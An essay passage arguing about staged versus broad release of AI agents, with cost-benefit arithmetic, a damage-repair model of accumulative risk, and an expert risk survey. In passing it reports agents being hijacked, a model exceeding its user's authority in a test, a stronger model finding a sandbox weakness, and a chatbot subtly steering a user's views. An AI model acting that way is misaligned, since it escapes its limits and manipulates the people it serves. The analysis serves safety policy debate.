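Delaying release by a month deprives people of the agent's benefits. The imaginary agent saved its users $6 million worth of time a day and did $900,000 of harm, for a net benefit of $5.1 million a day. If the company spends a month with 100,000 users when it could have had 10 million, people lose about $153 million in net benefits. The delay prevents about 60 of the serious errors, so it is worthwhile only if each of them would cost more than about $2.5 million.

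On these numbers, delaying the whole agent to prevent 60 wrong purchases, or even 60 lost house deposits, would make no sense. But if the company would miss the error for a month among 10 million users and catch it among 100,000 closely watched users, the delay would prevent about 900 errors. It would then be worthwhile if each error cost more than about $170,000.

The company can also delay the risky actions without delaying the rest. It could let everyone use the agent to compare prices, fill shopping carts and draft emails, but allow only the 100,000 early users to have it send money or disclose personal information. Most people would get most of the benefit right away, and the company would learn about the dangerous errors from a group small enough to monitor closely. Prepaid cards and payment limits could protect the early users.

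Anthropic's original argument for early release was based on a different problem with waiting, which is that a company would start with a much more dangerous model and no experience. This is a serious concern, and the progress in filtering out hostile instructions suggests that experience helps. But it only justifies releasing weak agents to some people, not to everyone, because a company would gain considerable experience from 100,000 users over a year.

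Releasing a weak agent to many people can also make the later release of a strong one more dangerous, because the strong agent may inherit the weak one's permissions. When a company replaces the model inside an agent, the user's logins, saved cards and standing approvals can stay in place. For example, someone might connect their email to an agent that struggles to reply to a message. The new model might then have access to the same inbox and be able to search ten years of messages in a minute, find an old password and use it to log in to another account, even though the user never decided to give such a capable model access.

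OpenAI's internal model shows how a stronger model can make old limits inadequate. The sandbox had a weakness that earlier models didn't search long enough to find. A user's permissions could have the same problem. An agent might have access to a company's whole file system and do no harm only because it never looks beyond one folder.

People also get used to trusting an agent. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users let it run without approvals about twice as often as new users. If they learned that habit with a model that stopped whenever it was blocked, the habit may not suit a model that keeps going.

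A stronger model can also be safer with the same access. Claude Opus 5 was much harder to hijack than Opus 4.8, and GPT-6 Astra never exceeded its user's authority in a test where the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol often did. Users who kept a weak agent because they distrusted the new one could end up worse off. A sensible rule would make permissions to make payments, delete files or send personal information expire when the agent gets a substantially different model, and let the user renew them with one decision. Companies would have to save this for large changes, because people asked to renew permissions every week will soon stop reading the question.

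### Can many small harms become a large one?

The defenders' distinction between catastrophes and smaller harms depends on the assumption that small harms stay small. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions this assumption for existential risks, which threaten human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause such a disaster.

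On the decisive view, an existential catastrophe happens in one overwhelming event, such as a superintelligent AI taking control. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event" and excludes combinations of events that are merely bad in total. On the accumulative view, AI causes many smaller harms, including fraud, misinformation, lost privacy and lost jobs, which together weaken markets, democratic institutions and trust between people. Eventually these systems become so fragile that a moderate shock makes one fail, its failure brings down others that depend on it, and society can't recover.

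These harms undercut the case for early release only if the damage lasts and makes further damage harder to repair. A large total loss isn't enough. Twenty million $50 errors spread over a year would cost $1 billion, which the world economy can easily absorb.

Suppose that AI fraud does 9 units of damage a month to people's trust in online payments, while banks and the police repair 20% of the existing damage each month. The damage levels off at 45 units, because 20% of 45 is 9, so trust doesn't collapse even though the fraud never stops.

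Now suppose that damage also makes repair harder, perhaps because victims stop cooperating with their banks. For each unit of damage *D*, the monthly repair rate falls by 0.1 percentage points:

damage repaired each month = *D* × (0.2 − 0.001*D*)

With 9 units of new damage a month, the total still levels off, at about 68 units. But repair peaks at 10 units a month, when *D* is 100, so if new damage rises to 11 units a month, repair can't keep up and the damage grows without limit. A large enough shock, the kind of trigger Kasirzadeh describes, can have the same effect even if new damage stays at 9 units a month, because once the total passes about 132 units, repair falls below 9 units a month and keeps falling.

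The model shows only that accumulation could lead to collapse. Nobody knows the real repair rate, or whether damage lowers it at all. Kasirzadeh leaves setting critical thresholds to other work, so a company can't yet use the hypothesis to determine how much fraud or spam is too much. People may also repair damage faster as it grows, since a bank that loses more money to fraud has more reason to prevent it.

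Curl is a small example of how harm can weaken a system that protects people. When the project ended its rewards because of bad reports, researchers lost a reason to look for security flaws, which could leave more flaws for criminals to find. This fits the accumulative view. But AI tools had also helped a researcher find real bugs in curl, which counts against that view.

Accumulating harm would also be hard to detect through iterative deployment. The position paper *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, October 2026) gives three reasons. Slow change has no dramatic moment that attracts attention. Its causes are hard to separate, since someone who becomes isolated while using a chatbot may be using it because they were already lonely. Changes in people's lives are also harder to measure than the quality of one answer.

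Li and colleagues describe a user who keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Every reply could be kind, plausible and within the rules. Over time, though, the chatbot could learn which explanations the user likes and make other views harder to consider. A reviewer who read the replies one at a time would find nothing to report. An agent could have a similar effect by always choosing the same few shops, or by answering so many of a user's messages that friends stop writing.

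Research on social media gives some reason to look for such effects. In a study that Li and colleagues cite, people who got positive reactions to posts expressing moral outrage were more likely to express it again. Another study found that the link between social media use and adolescents' well-being was positive for some, negative for others, and weak or absent for the rest, so an average could hide the people who were worse off. Li and colleagues say these findings suggest what to study in AI but don't prove that repeated use is harmful. They also cite research in which AI companions made people feel less lonely for a while. Their argument is best read as a reason to follow users over months, which a company can do during a small release as well as a large one.

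Experts on AI risk worry about both sudden and gradual harm. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 of them from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their minds. The experts rated 24 risks over the next five years on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These five risks ranked highest if companies and governments took no further measures:

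| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The severity scores are too close for the order to mean much. The probabilities are more informative, and they support the defenders' case, because the two risks most likely to become catastrophic both depend heavily on what a model can do. But a model doesn't need unusual ability to spread false information, which the experts still gave about a one in eight chance of causing a catastrophe. "Overreliance and unsafe use", the category closest to trusting an agent too much, ranked only 20th for severity but came eighth when the experts each named the three risks that concerned them most.

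These numbers are opinions and could be much too high. Experts who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with good forecasting records do. The experts also answered before Muse and Dots existed, so they had seen little of what happens when millions of people give agents access to their accounts.

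Whether a risk counts as catastrophic also depends on where researchers set the threshold. For their survey, Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion in financial losses, then raised it to $100 billion after a pilot, partly because some AI risks were already causing more than $10 billion of damage a year by existing estimates. A risk can therefore cause $10 billion of damage every year, ten times California's threshold for a single incident, and still fall short of the survey's threshold for catastrophe.

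Competition between developers affects release dates most directly. The survey defined it as a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems. The argument for early release depends on companies releasing agents when they can learn from the release safely and pausing when they find a serious fault, but a company afraid of losing users to a competitor may do neither.
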